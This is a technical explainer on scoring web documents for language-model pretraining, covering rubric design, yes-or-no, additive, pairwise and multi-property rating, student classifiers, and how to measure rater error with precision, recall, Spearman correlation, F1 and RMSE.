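# Scoring training documents with a language model: how the filtering is done, how it goes wrong and how to check it

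## Why training documents are scored, and the terms needed

Developers build a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model step by step so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large collection of documents, called the pretraining corpus. A token is a word, part of a word, or a single character or byte, depending on the program that splits the text. For recent models, the corpus runs to trillions of tokens, which is more than any team could read. Much of the raw text is also useless for training, so developers need an automatic way to choose documents. Many now use an existing language model to score documents against written criteria, and keep the ones that score well.

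### Where the text comes from and why most of it goes

Most of the raw material is web text, and the usual source is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has copied web pages since 2007 and offers the copies for free. Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* gives the archive's size as over 300 billion pages. The October 2026 crawl added 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of content, according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Only 830 million of the addresses were new. The crawler had visited the rest before, which is one reason the archive holds so many copies of the same page.

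Raw pages also contain menus, advertisements, error messages and meaningless strings of characters. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the makers of the Pile, a corpus from 2020, looked for its most common thirteen-token sequences and found repeated characters, including a row of dashes that appeared 11 million times.

In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a stage-by-stage count for an English corpus they built at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, from the 2013 to 2024 crawls.

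| Stage | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raw documents | 184.9 |
| After removing exact copies | 41.4 |
| After blocking spam and adult sites | 39.1 |
| After hand-written rules | 34.2 |
| After scoring by a model | 23.2 |
| After removing near-copies | 6.4 |

About 3.5% of the documents remained. Roughly nine tenths of those the team removed were copies or near-copies. The rules and the model, which filter on the text itself, removed 15.9 billion documents, or four in ten of those that reached them. The team then sampled 2 trillion tokens from the remaining 6.4 billion documents, favouring those with high scores.

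### What better data has been worth

In 2026, researchers compared how much better data and better model design had each reduced the computation needed to train a model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and similar design choices) and one public corpus. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and corpus, and averaged the results over ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. The 2019 corpus was about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 corpus came from a far larger crawl, and its makers had filtered it with a trained classifier. The newer corpus cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On this measure, data improvements contributed a bit over three times as much as model improvements.

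The experiments were small, though, and the largest runs used only 10^19 arithmetic operations. One of the 200-billion-token test runs in *CuraWeb* took about 360 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Small models have little capacity to spare for junk, so clean data probably helps them more than it would help a large one. Several design changes of those years mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, and experiments this small cannot measure that benefit. The corpora also differed in size, text extraction and duplication, so the factor of twelve is an estimate for data work as a whole. Nobody has separated out the part due to scoring.

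### Filtering before language models did the rating

The oldest method still in wide use is a list of hand-written rules. For the C4 corpus in 2020, Google researchers dropped any page with fewer than five sentences and any page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. A year later, DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model removed documents shorter than 50 words or longer than 100,000, and documents in which a repeated line made up more than 30% of the text. Such rules take almost no compute to run and anyone can inspect them, but they measure only surface features of the text. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the obscenity list can remove legal and medical pages. It also reports that C4's requirement that lines end in a punctuation mark removes about 30% of tokens, which is why the makers of the later FineWeb corpus replaced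 it with milder rules. Li and colleagues found that a rule meant to remove garbled pages, which have a low share of letters, also removed pages full of mathematical formulas. The customary cut-offs would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents. After they dropped five rules, loosened three and exempted mathematics, science and code, they kept 34.2 billion.

Perplexity filtering replaces the rules with a statistical model of good text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a document. For a document of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

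$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, the same as for blind guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. The makers of CCNet, a 2020 pipeline, trained a very simple model on Wikipedia, one that predicts each token from the four before it, and computed the perplexity of every paragraph in a crawl. They took low perplexity as a sign that a paragraph resembled Wikipedia. The weakness is easy to see: good writing that is unlike an encyclopaedia comes out badly, while stock phrases can come out well because they are so predictable.

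A reference-set classifier learns the difference between good and ordinary text from examples. OpenAI trained one for GPT-3 in 2020, using Wikipedia, two collections of books and a set of Reddit-linked pages as the good examples and unfiltered Common Crawl as the ordinary ones. The classifier scores each web document by how closely it resembles the good examples. In the standard version, the developer ranks the documents by score and keeps a top fraction. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes this version, then asks whether such scores track quality at all. OpenAI added randomness so that some low-scoring documents got through, because no reference set contains every kind of good writing.

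The choice of reference set therefore matters a great deal, and its effects can be hard to foresee. Albalak and colleagues cite a study in which other researchers ran a replication of the GPT-3 filter on high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, though nobody had intended this. In 2024 Albalak and colleagues still considered it an open question whether quality filters helped at all. RefinedWeb, a well-regarded corpus of the time, was built without one, and the computation was used for stricter removal of duplicates instead.

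### Asking a model directly

With all of these methods, the developer has to express "good" indirectly, as a count or as a resemblance to something else. Once models could follow instructions, a developer could write the criterion in ordinary language and ask the model to score a document. QuRating (2024) had a model compare pairs of documents for qualities such as writing style and required expertise. AskLLM asked a model whether a document would be useful for pretraining, and FineWeb-Edu asked about educational value.

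Scoring every document with a large language model would take too much computation. At one second per document, a single copy of the model would need over 1,200 years to score the 39.1 billion documents that Li and colleagues had left after blocking unwanted sites. So developers have the large model score a sample and train a smaller, faster one to copy its scores, which *TBDFiltering* (2026) calls student-teacher quality filtering. The usual pipeline has five steps.

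1. The developer writes a *rubric*, the criteria in the prompt by which each document gets its score.
2. A *rater*, which is a large language model prompted with that rubric, scores a sample of documents. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o on 500,000 documents, about one for every 78,000 in the pool.
3. The developer trains a *student classifier*, a small and cheap model, to imitate the rater's scores, and runs it over the whole corpus. The one in *CuraWeb* has 300 million parameters.
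4. The developer sets a *threshold*, the score (or the share of top-ranked documents) at which keeping stops and discarding begins.
5. Someone checks the result. A *training comparison* means training identical models on differently filtered data and comparing how they perform. In a *manual audit*, people read a planned sample of kept and discarded documents to estimate how often the filter was wrong.

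Errors in one item on this list carry over to the items after it. If the rubric is vague, the rater's own biases affect its scores, and the student classifier then reproduces those biases across billions of documents.

Not every team follows all five steps. *MiniCPM4* (2025) used a language model's scores only to pick some of the good examples for a classifier. The others came from textbook-style material and curated web data, so the result is partly a student classifier and partly a reference-set classifier. The classifier is built with fastText, which is simple and very fast, to save computation. *TBDFiltering* groups similar documents into clusters, estimates each cluster's quality from a large model's ratings, and keeps or drops each cluster as a whole, so it doesn't train a student in the usual sense.

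### Two meanings of quality

People who filter training data use the word "quality" in two senses, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion. It can mean that a document meets the stated criteria, such as explaining something clearly at school level, which a careful reader can judge by reading the document. It can also mean that training on the document makes the model better, which this text will call *usefulness*. Even a careful reader can't tell whether a document is useful in this sense by reading it.

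Xu and colleagues use the latter meaning. They define an example as high quality for a given training run if using some of the training budget on it improves the chosen objective, starting from the model's current state. Quality therefore depends on the model and the objective as well as the text. For example, a clear article on photosynthesis meets the rubric every time it appears, but the model will learn very little from its hundredth copy.

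Choosing a corpus by its score alone can mean choosing one that trains a worse model. Li and colleagues scored five corpora with their own student classifier, on criteria such as knowledge and educational value, and then trained a model of 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each. FineWeb-Edu had the highest combined score, 0.610, against 0.521 for CuraWeb, but the model trained on it had the lowest average across ten benchmarks, 44.3%, against 48.1% for CuraWeb. Even Nemotron-CC, which had the lowest score of the five, produced a better model than FineWeb-Edu. This is one comparison, by a team testing its own product, and the corpora differ in other ways. Three subjects make up 48% of FineWeb-Edu, for example, while the three largest in CuraWeb make up about 27%. Narrow coverage could account for much of the gap.

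QuRating produced a milder case. Xu and colleagues report that selecting documents for writing style gave the models with the lowest perplexity, but those models did hardly any better on practical tasks than models trained on randomly chosen documents. The rater may have judged style perfectly well, but better-written documents were not what the models needed to improve on those tasks.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

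A filter can make two kinds of error. A *wrongly kept* document passes the filter without meeting its criteria (in statistics, a false positive). A *wrongly discarded* document meets the criteria, but the filter removes it (a false negative). As an example with invented numbers, suppose people read 10,000 documents from an unfiltered corpus and compare their verdicts with the filter's.

| | Meets the criteria | Does not meet them |
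|---|---|---|
| Kept | 800 | 400 (wrongly kept) |
| Discarded | 200 (wrongly discarded) | 8,600 |

Three figures summarise the table. *Prevalence* is the share of the unfiltered corpus that meets the criteria (1,000 of 10,000, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of kept documents that meet the criteria (800 of 1,200, or 67%). *Recall* is the share of documents meeting the criteria that the filter keeps (800 of 1,000, or 80%). Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Precision also depends on prevalence. When few documents meet the criteria, wrongly kept documents can outnumber correctly kept ones, even if the filter accepts only a small share of the documents it should reject.

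Accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures. The filter in the table classifies 9,400 of 10,000 documents correctly, but a third of the documents it keeps should have been discarded. A filter that discarded everything would still classify 9,000 correctly.

The precision of two filters can be compared only if both figures are calculated over the same group of documents, either those kept or those removed, and papers differ on which they use. Li and colleagues report a precision of 90% for their hand-written rules, and from the context they seem to mean the share of *removed* documents that deserved removal. Calculated that way, the invented filter's precision is 98% (8,600 of 8,800) instead of 67%.

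## Writing the question the model is asked

A filter can have high precision and still produce a poor corpus if its rubric describes the wrong kind of document. Developers have mostly used four forms of question.

| Form | What the rater receives | What comes back | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One document, one question | The probability of "yes" | Cheap, and fine enough to rank documents |
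| Additive scale | One document, a list of criteria worth a point each | A total, usually 0 to 5 | A person can check the score against the list |
| Pairwise comparison | Two documents, one question | The probability that one beats the other | Picks up small differences |
| Separate properties | One document, several scales | A value for each property | The developer can decide later what to filter on |

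### A yes-or-no question

For Ask-LLM, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, marked off the document from the rest of the prompt and asked the rater whether it contained an "informative signal" for pretraining a large language model. They explained that an informative document should be well formatted, hold some usable knowledge of the world and have no harmful, racist or sexist content. The rater could choose between "yes" and "no", and the score of a document $x$ was

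$$s(x)=P(\text{“yes”}\mid \text{prompt}(x))$$

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can use the probability of "yes" as a document's score without having the model write an answer. A document that scores 0.92 ranks above one that scores 0.71, though the model's written answer would be "yes" for both. The developer then sorts the corpus by score and keeps the highest-scoring documents.

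To test this, Sachdeva and colleagues compared 19 ways of choosing documents from C4, which holds 184 billion tokens. They kept between 10% and 80% of it, trained two sizes of Google's T5 model, with 60 million and 800 million parameters, and evaluated them on 111 tasks. Every model trained on 524 billion tokens, so a model given a tenth of C4 went through its data about 28 times, and a model given all of C4 went through it just under three times. The larger model outperformed one trained on all of C4 when it was trained on the 60% that Ask-LLM scored highest, and it trained 70% faster. Keeping only the 10% that Ask-LLM scored highest also gave better results than using the full dataset.

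The most detailed results for Ask-LLM are for keeping 20% of C4. Averaged over all tasks, Ask-LLM closed 33% of the gap between the larger model and the next size up. Perplexity filtering, with a scoring model of the same size, made the larger model worse by about as much. The gain for the smaller model was only 4%. Gains also varied a lot between tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the larger model scored 43.6% with Ask-LLM's selection and 40.7% with all of C4, but it scored 43.3% with a randomly chosen fifth of C4. C4 was a fairly weak corpus to start from. A simpler classifier later beat Ask-LLM in a direct comparison.

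The prompt has two weaknesses that are easy to repeat. It combines several conditions in one question, so a low score could mean the page is messy, empty or racist, and the developer can't tell which. It also asks how useful the page would be for training, which the rater can only guess from how the page reads.

In *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection*, Kong, Gunter and Pang (2024) of Apple asked a narrower question, whether the text was educational and engaging for a college student of science or the humanities. They used the model's written answer instead of the answer's probability. The smallest model they tried, with 7 billion parameters, answered "yes" for about 98% of documents, so selecting on its answers would remove very little. The probability of "yes" might still have varied enough to separate those documents.

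### A point for each criterion

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages for educational value (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Under their prompt, a page's score starts at zero and rises by one point for each of five criteria it meets, paraphrased below.

1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also carries advertisements.
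2. It deals with matters relevant to education, but superficially, in a disorganised way or mixed with other material.
3. It is coherent, suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
4. It is clear and consistent, much like a textbook chapter, and no harder than grade school.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at that level, with detailed reasoning and nothing complex or off the subject.

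The team tried several formats and found this one worked best, though they give no figures for the comparison. They say this is because the rater can judge one criterion at a time and build up the total, whereas a single rating makes it pick from ready-made categories.

That explanation doesn't quite fit the prompt. The second criterion mostly describes faults, and a first-rate textbook chapter does not literally meet it. The rater has to treat the criteria as successive levels, so that a page that reaches the fourth is taken to have passed the second. Someone writing a new additive rubric would do better to award points for things that can be true independently, such as "explains a concept" and "contains a worked example". The total is then the number of criteria the page meets, and a person checking a score of 3 can see which points it earned.

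Penedo and colleagues aimed the rubric at grade-school and middle-school knowledge to stop the rater from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers, which are dense with knowledge but teach very little to anyone outside the field. The prompt is less clear about the level. It refers to teaching "from primary school to grade school", which are much the same thing in American usage, so the prompt leaves unclear whether a page for thirteen-year-olds is too hard for the fourth point.

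### Comparing two documents

Most people find it easier to decide which of two essays is better than to score either one out of ten. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, thought the same might hold for language models. In four separate questions, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo which of two texts had the more polished and beautiful style, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value, and needed more expertise to understand. Small changes in wording affected the model's choices. "Beautiful" favoured literary writing and "polished" favoured academic writing, so they used both. Adding "trivia" to "facts" helped the model pick out texts on niche topics and fictional worlds.

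The evidence that comparing documents works better than marking them one at a time comes from a small case study. The team ranked ten documents by writing style, then had the model either mark each from 1 to 10 or compare all 45 pairs. They measured agreement with their own ranking using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Comparisons scored 0.79 and single marks 0.61. Ignoring ties, that means comparisons agreed with the team on about 40 of the 45 pairs, and single marks on about 36. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since the difference is about four pairs and the study tested only one quality with a model from 2023, but the result agrees with older research on how people grade essays.

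A filter needs a score for each document, so the comparisons have to become scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each document a score $s$ and sets the probability that B beats A to

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}$$

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalent form that is easier to calculate by hand. Each document has a strength $\gamma=e^{s}$, and B beats A with probability $\gamma_B/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$.

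Take three pages, A, B and C. The rater prefers B to A with probability 0.75, or three to one, so if A has a strength of 1, B has a strength of 3. It prefers C to B with probability 0.8, or four to one, so C has a strength of 12. Taking natural logarithms gives scores of 0, 1.10 and 2.48. The rater has not compared A with C, but the formula predicts that C would win with probability 12/13, or 92%.

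Now suppose the rater does compare them and prefers C with a probability of only 85%. No three scores can match all three answers, so the developer uses the scores that make the answers most likely. Those are 0, 0.91 and 2.07, which imply probabilities of 71%, 76% and 89% instead of the observed 75%, 80% and 85%.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would change nothing. C's 2.07 means that it beats the other two, but all three pages could still be rubbish. Pairwise scores only rank the documents, so the developer has to read some to find where the acceptable ones begin.

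Wettig and colleagues trained a small model to predict a document's score from its text, adjusting it until the differences between its scores matched the rater's preferences. They could not have solved for each document's score separately, because their 250,000 comparisons per question came from about 500,000 documents. A typical document therefore appeared in only one pair, which is far too few to determine its score. They also asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers, because language models tend to prefer a text for its position in the prompt.

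To test the scores, the team trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens chosen from 260 billion. Selecting documents by educational value worked best, raising the average over ten tasks by 1.8 points compared with random selection. Random selection needed about 50% more training to achieve the same result. In that run, high-scoring documents were more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. When the team kept only the top-scoring documents, the models did very well on some tasks and poorly on others.

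Pairwise rating now takes fewer model calls than it did for Wettig and colleagues, who generated several answers to each question to estimate how sure the rater was. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) read the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" directly, as Ask-LLM does with "yes". On 500 test samples, the resulting estimates differed from those of repeated questioning by less than 0.03 on average and took a twentieth of the calls. For most criteria, they also told the rater not to base its choice on length, order or language.

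### Several scores instead of one

A single score combines qualities that a developer may want to separate. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) criticize the FineWeb-Edu approach for this in *propella-1*. A legal analysis can contain careful reasoning and still get a low educational score because it wasn't written to teach. A page with a high educational score may be out of date, be full of marketing or contain someone's personal details. The developer can't recover these separate qualities from the score.

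Their system, propella-1, describes each document by 18 properties in six groups.

| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Core content | Integrity, share of real content, length, one-sentence description |
| Classification | Type of content, business sector, type of technical content |
| Quality and value | Writing quality, information density, educational value, reasoning |
| Audience and purpose | Audience level, commercial bias, how quickly the content dates |
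| Safety | Harmful content, personal information |
| Geography | Relevant region, relevant country |

Most of these are ordered scales of four to six levels. Idahl and colleagues included a property only if it made a concrete filter possible, and they dropped or merged overlapping candidates. A developer can then select documents with strong reasoning, little commercial bias and no personal information, and can change that rule later without rescoring the documents.

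Other teams use fewer or more scales. The rubric in *CuraWeb* has nine dimensions, each scored separately from 0 to 3, with a written description of each level. Four cover expression, such as coherence, four cover value, such as knowledge and reasoning, and one covers safety. Garrod and colleagues use 20 scales because they were selecting from a corpus that was already educational. A general score no longer separates such pages well, but how engaging, accurate and well sequenced they are can still vary independently.

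A detailed rubric makes the prompt long. The propella-1 rubric is about 8,000 words, and the full prompt is about 14,000 tokens, which is longer than most web pages. Idahl and colleagues trained their own small models to work from a prompt of about 800 tokens, but general-purpose models did worse with the short version than with the long one.

The case for scoring many properties still rests more on convenience than on results. Idahl and colleagues evaluated propella-1 by how well it agreed with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which does not show that filtering on its properties produces better models. Garrod and colleagues did train small models on their selections and got a higher average on nine benchmarks than with FineWeb-Edu, but they did only one run per dataset, and the gains were concentrated in particular tasks. Someone also has to write a rule that combines the properties into a single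 decision to keep or discard a document, and that rule can be as badly chosen as any rubric.

### One page under two rubrics

Here is an invented post from a cycling forum.

> Re: clicking noise. Mine did this too. It clicked once for every turn of the pedals, so it wasn't the wheels, which go round about three times as often. Swapped the pedals for an old pair and it still clicked. Then I noticed it stopped whenever I stood up, so it had to be something that carries my weight when I sit. Took the seat post out, greased it, silent ever since. Also selling a helmet, £15, message me.

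Suppose one developer uses the FineWeb-Edu rubric and keeps pages that score 3 or more, as Penedo and colleagues did. Another keeps pages that score 2 or more on an invented scale for reasoning: 0 for none, 1 for conclusions without reasons, 2 for a reason behind at least one conclusion, and 3 for ruling out alternatives with evidence. A careful reader might score the post like this.

| Rubric | Reading of the post | Score | Outcome |
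|---|---|---|---|
| School-level educational value | Some basic practical information despite the advertisement (1 point). Relevant to learning, but informal and far from any curriculum (1 point). Introduces no key school concept (0). | 2 of 5 | Discarded |
| Reasoning | Rules out the wheels by counting clicks and the pedals by swapping them, then finds the cause from when the noise stops. | 3 of 3 | Kept |

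Neither score is a mistake. If the first developer wanted to keep posts like this one, the rubric is at fault, and a more capable rater would only discard them more reliably.

### Choices about the text and the answer

Many documents are too long or too expensive to show in full. Kong and colleagues gave the rater the middle 1,500 tokens of each document and noted in the prompt that the first and last words might be cut. Without such a note, a rater could mistake the cut for bad writing. Using the middle avoids menus at the top of a page, but it can also miss the title and introduction. Wettig and colleagues compared extracts of at most 512 tokens. To score longer documents with their trained model, they split each one into segments and averaged the segment scores, weighted by length. An excellent passage in a long, dull page barely raises such an average. The propella-1 models accept up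 to about 64,000 tokens, enough for nearly any web page.

Examples in the prompt help a weak rater slightly. Kong and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter rater five documents that a 70-billion-parameter model had already labelled. The average benchmark score of models trained on the resulting selection rose from 48.1 to 48.8, compared with 48.6 for unfiltered data and 51.4 for the larger rater's selection. When they tried three wordings of the same question, scores ranged from 49.9 to 50.9 with a 13-billion-parameter rater and from 51.0 to 51.4 with the largest rater.

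Many prompts ask for a reason as well as a score. Because a model writes from left to right, the reason can change the score only if it comes first, though a reason given afterwards may help a person who is checking the work. Penedo and colleagues asked for a justification of up to 100 words before the score. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), the rater thinks about the document and writes a short critique on each of five dimensions, along with a score from 1 to 5.

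Asking a model to reason before it gives a score can make the score worse, at least in experiments on judging chatbot answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that models giving scores did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, provided that the researchers used the full spread of probabilities over the possible scores. Once a model has written its reasons, it tends to put nearly all the probability on one score, so the spread no longer reflects its earlier uncertainty. When the model had to name the better of two answers instead, reasoning usually helped, especially with small models.

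Using the full spread means replacing the single most likely score with a weighted average,

$$\bar s(x)=\sum_{k} k\,P(k\mid \text{prompt}(x))$$

where $k$ runs over the permitted scores. Suppose the rater gives the cycling post a 1 with probability 0.1, a 2 with 0.6 and a 3 with 0.3. The average is 2.2. Another page, with probability 0.4 on 1 and 0.6 on 2, gets 1.6. Both would come out as a plain 2. Wang and colleagues found the average more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because whole numbers produce so many ties. With a nine-point scale and no written reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave both answers the same score 35% of the time.

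No scoring range is best for every model and task. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested ranges of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 with six small models on tasks such as judging summaries and translations. Each range worked best for at least one combination of model and task. In most runs, averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, worked better than using a single whole-number score. None of these tasks involved scoring training documents, so a developer should repeat the comparison on a few hundred hand-scored pages. The weighted average also requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

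Some answers don't contain a usable score. The rater may write "between 3 and 4", omit the closing line or refuse. Penedo and colleagues asked for a fixed final phrase, which a program can search for. Idahl and colleagues restricted the model to generating tokens that fit a fixed structure with a list of permitted values, so every answer is readable, though it may still be wrong. Refusals need separate attention because they are not random. Commercial models would not score some of the problematic documents, so Idahl and colleagues scored a small set by hand. Dropping those documents would have left their models with fewer examples of the pages that the safety properties are meant to catch.

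### Code, mathematics and other languages

A rubric written for general prose can misjudge code. *Introspective X Training* found that better scores on code were not consistently associated with better results. A likely reason is that the rubric gave good scores to conventional, well-structured boilerplate, the standard code that programmers copy from one project to the next.

Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, measured the problem more directly. They took 20,000 samples in ten programming languages, trained a model for a single step on each, and recorded how much better it then predicted the solutions to various programming tasks. They also had GPT-4o score each sample's educational value from 1 to 5. Up to 90% of the samples got a 1 or a 2, and the measured benefit tended to fall as the score rose from 1 to 4, though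 it rose for some tasks, such as short exercises in Java. This is a poor sign for a rubric meant to find useful code, but it doesn't prove that a filter based on the scores would fail, because the effect of one training step is tiny and noisy.

In the same experiment, samples that helped with short programming exercises tended to hurt performance on data-science problems, even when both were in Python. This suggests that a question about "good code" is too broad, and that a code rubric should name the kind of programming the model is meant to learn. In an early example from 2023, Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 about a file's value to a student learning basic coding concepts. The rubric should also tell the rater how to treat configuration files, generated code and boilerplate.

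For mathematics, the school-level limit is the first thing to change. Under the FineWeb-Edu rubric, a clear proof at university level loses the fourth and fifth points for being too advanced. The rubric was still better for mathematics than no rubric. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 9.9 on Wikipedia's mathematics articles, compared with 12.7 for one trained on unscored FineWeb. A mathematics rubric also needs instructions for formulas, including how much damage to them is acceptable. The rubric in *CuraWeb* lists "abnormal symbols" among the signs of the lowest writing score, and a rater could easily apply that to a page of equations, particularly if text extraction has damaged them.

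Text in languages other than English needs different standards for some properties but not others. The propella-1 rubric, which covers 57 languages, tells the rater to check that non-Latin scripts have the right character encoding, and to expect fewer words for the same content in Turkish and Finnish, where one word can express what takes several in English. For Japanese and Korean, it explains how to judge whether the level of politeness suits the text. It also warns against inferring the place a document is about from its language, since a Spanish article about Asian markets is not about Latin America. Idahl and colleagues added the one-sentence description late in the process so that English-speaking staff could browse documents they can't read.

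## Choosing the rating model and measuring its errors

Two models given the same rubric can score the same page differently. Before paying for hundreds of thousands of scores, a developer can have people score a few hundred documents under the rubric, run each candidate model on the same documents, and see which model's scores are closest to the people's.

### A few hundred human labels

In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) did this for JQL, a filtering system for 35 European languages. They kept the FineWeb-Edu rubric and drew English pages that Llama 3 70B had already scored with it. They took 100 pages for each score from 0 to 4 and all 11 available pages with a score of 5. A random sample of the web would have contained very few good pages, making it hard to tell whether a rater recognises them.

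Fifteen people, most of them computer scientists from the team's own lab, scored the 511 pages, with three people to a page. The label was the majority score, or the average if all three differed. In a pilot, some annotators partly misunderstood the task despite having the written rubric, so the team held a training session before the main scoring. At least two of the three then agreed on 78.5% of the pages, but on 14% the highest and lowest scores were three or more points apart. Since trained people disagreed with each other, a rating model can't be expected to match their labels perfectly.

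The original FineWeb-Edu rater, Llama 3 70B, also gave high scores much more often than people did. It gave 111 of the pages a 4 or a 5. People gave only 15 pages in the whole set a score that high, so they rated at least 96 of the 111 at 3 or below.

Ali and colleagues covered the other languages by translating the pages with DeepL or GPT-4o and keeping the English labels. Native speakers checked 42 translations in each of six languages and found between 88% and 98% of them free of serious faults. Translation saves a lot of labelling, but it tests the raters on translated English web pages, and pages originally written in Finnish or Greek may be harder to judge.

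### Ranking well with the wrong scores

Twelve open models then scored every page three times in every language, following English instructions. Ali and colleagues compared them mainly by Spearman correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and looks only at the order in which they put the documents. If no documents tie, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of documents and $d_i$ is the difference between document $i$'s place in the rater's ranking and its place in the human one. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

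The usual alternative, the F1 score, treats each score from 0 to 5 as a separate category. For each category it combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and the macro version averages the six results. F1 doesn't measure how far off a score is, so giving a 4 to a page that people scored 3 counts the same as giving it a 0. If people score five pages 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a rater scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the F1 score is 0 even though the Spearman correlation is 1.

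Something close to this happened with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The table gives averages over the 35 languages for eight of the twelve raters.

| Rater | Spearman correlation | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.699 | 0.111 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.684 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.682 | 0.237 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.680 | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.640 | 0.207 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.630 | 0.307 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.626 | 0.125 |
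| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.462 | 0.111 |

Gemma 3 27B ranked the pages best but had one of the worst F1 scores. Above the very smallest models, size was a poor guide to performance, since Gemma 2 9B did better than both Gemma 2 27B and a Qwen model eight times its own size. Llama 3.2 3B failed to produce a valid score in three attempts for half the pages. The top four models are too close to rank with confidence, because the 35 languages are translations of the same 511 pages and averaging over them doesn't add new pages. These models are also old now, so the method is more useful than the ranking.

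Ali and colleagues grouped the English originals by human score and published the share of each group that received each score from Gemma and from Mistral. From those shares we can work out, to within a page or two, how many pages each model would have kept. For example, the developer might want the 119 pages that people scored 3 or higher.

| Rater and threshold | Pages kept | Wanted pages among them | Precision | Recall |
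|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 3 or more | 135 | 75 | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma, 3 or more | 316 | 118 | 37% | 99% |
| Gemma, 4 or more | 133 | 73 | 55% | 61% |

With a threshold of 3, Gemma keeps more than twice as many pages as Mistral, and most of the extra ones are pages that people scored 2 or lower. Gemma scores the same pages about a point higher than Mistral does, so raising its threshold to 4 makes the two filters almost interchangeable. A developer who chose by F1 would have rejected a good rater because of this difference. A developer who used Gemma with FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 without checking it would have done worse, by filling the corpus with mediocre pages. Ali and colleagues therefore cut at a percentage of the ranking instead of a fixed score. All the precision figures would be lower on a real crawl, where good pages are much rarer than in this sample.

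Spearman correlation can also mislead, because it rewards correct ordering anywhere in the list. People gave 186 of the 511 pages a 0, so a rating model can get a good part of its correlation by ranking those pages last, even if it confuses the 2s and 3s that the filter's decisions depend on. Precision and recall are therefore worth computing too, with each candidate's threshold set to keep the same share of documents.

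### One student and a hundred texts

A team without fifteen colleagues available can still do a version of this. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) used 100 texts to choose its rater. Fifty were Romanian web pages labelled by a volunteer, a master's student in computer science. The other fifty were English pages from FineWeb-Edu, which the team translated, keeping the educational scores from FineWeb-Edu's own classifier. That classifier was trained to imitate Llama 3 70B's scores, so half the test measured how well a candidate rater agreed with that imitation.

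They tried twelve models with the prompt in English and again in Romanian, and measured the root mean square error,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-h_i)^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the rater's score for text $i$ and $h_i$ is the reference score. The best result was 0.96, from Gemma 3 12B with the Romanian prompt, and the team used that combination to score over a million documents. Llama 3 70B had an error of 1.42 in English and 1.61 in Romanian, and it disregarded the instructions 21 and 35 times.

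RMSE penalises a constant offset in the scores, which Spearman correlation ignores. A rater that put every text in the correct order but scored each one exactly a point too high would have an RMSE of 1.0, and would have ranked below Gemma 3 12B. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. A developer should look at the two parts separately, because the average error is easy to correct afterwards and a high variance is what makes a rater bad.

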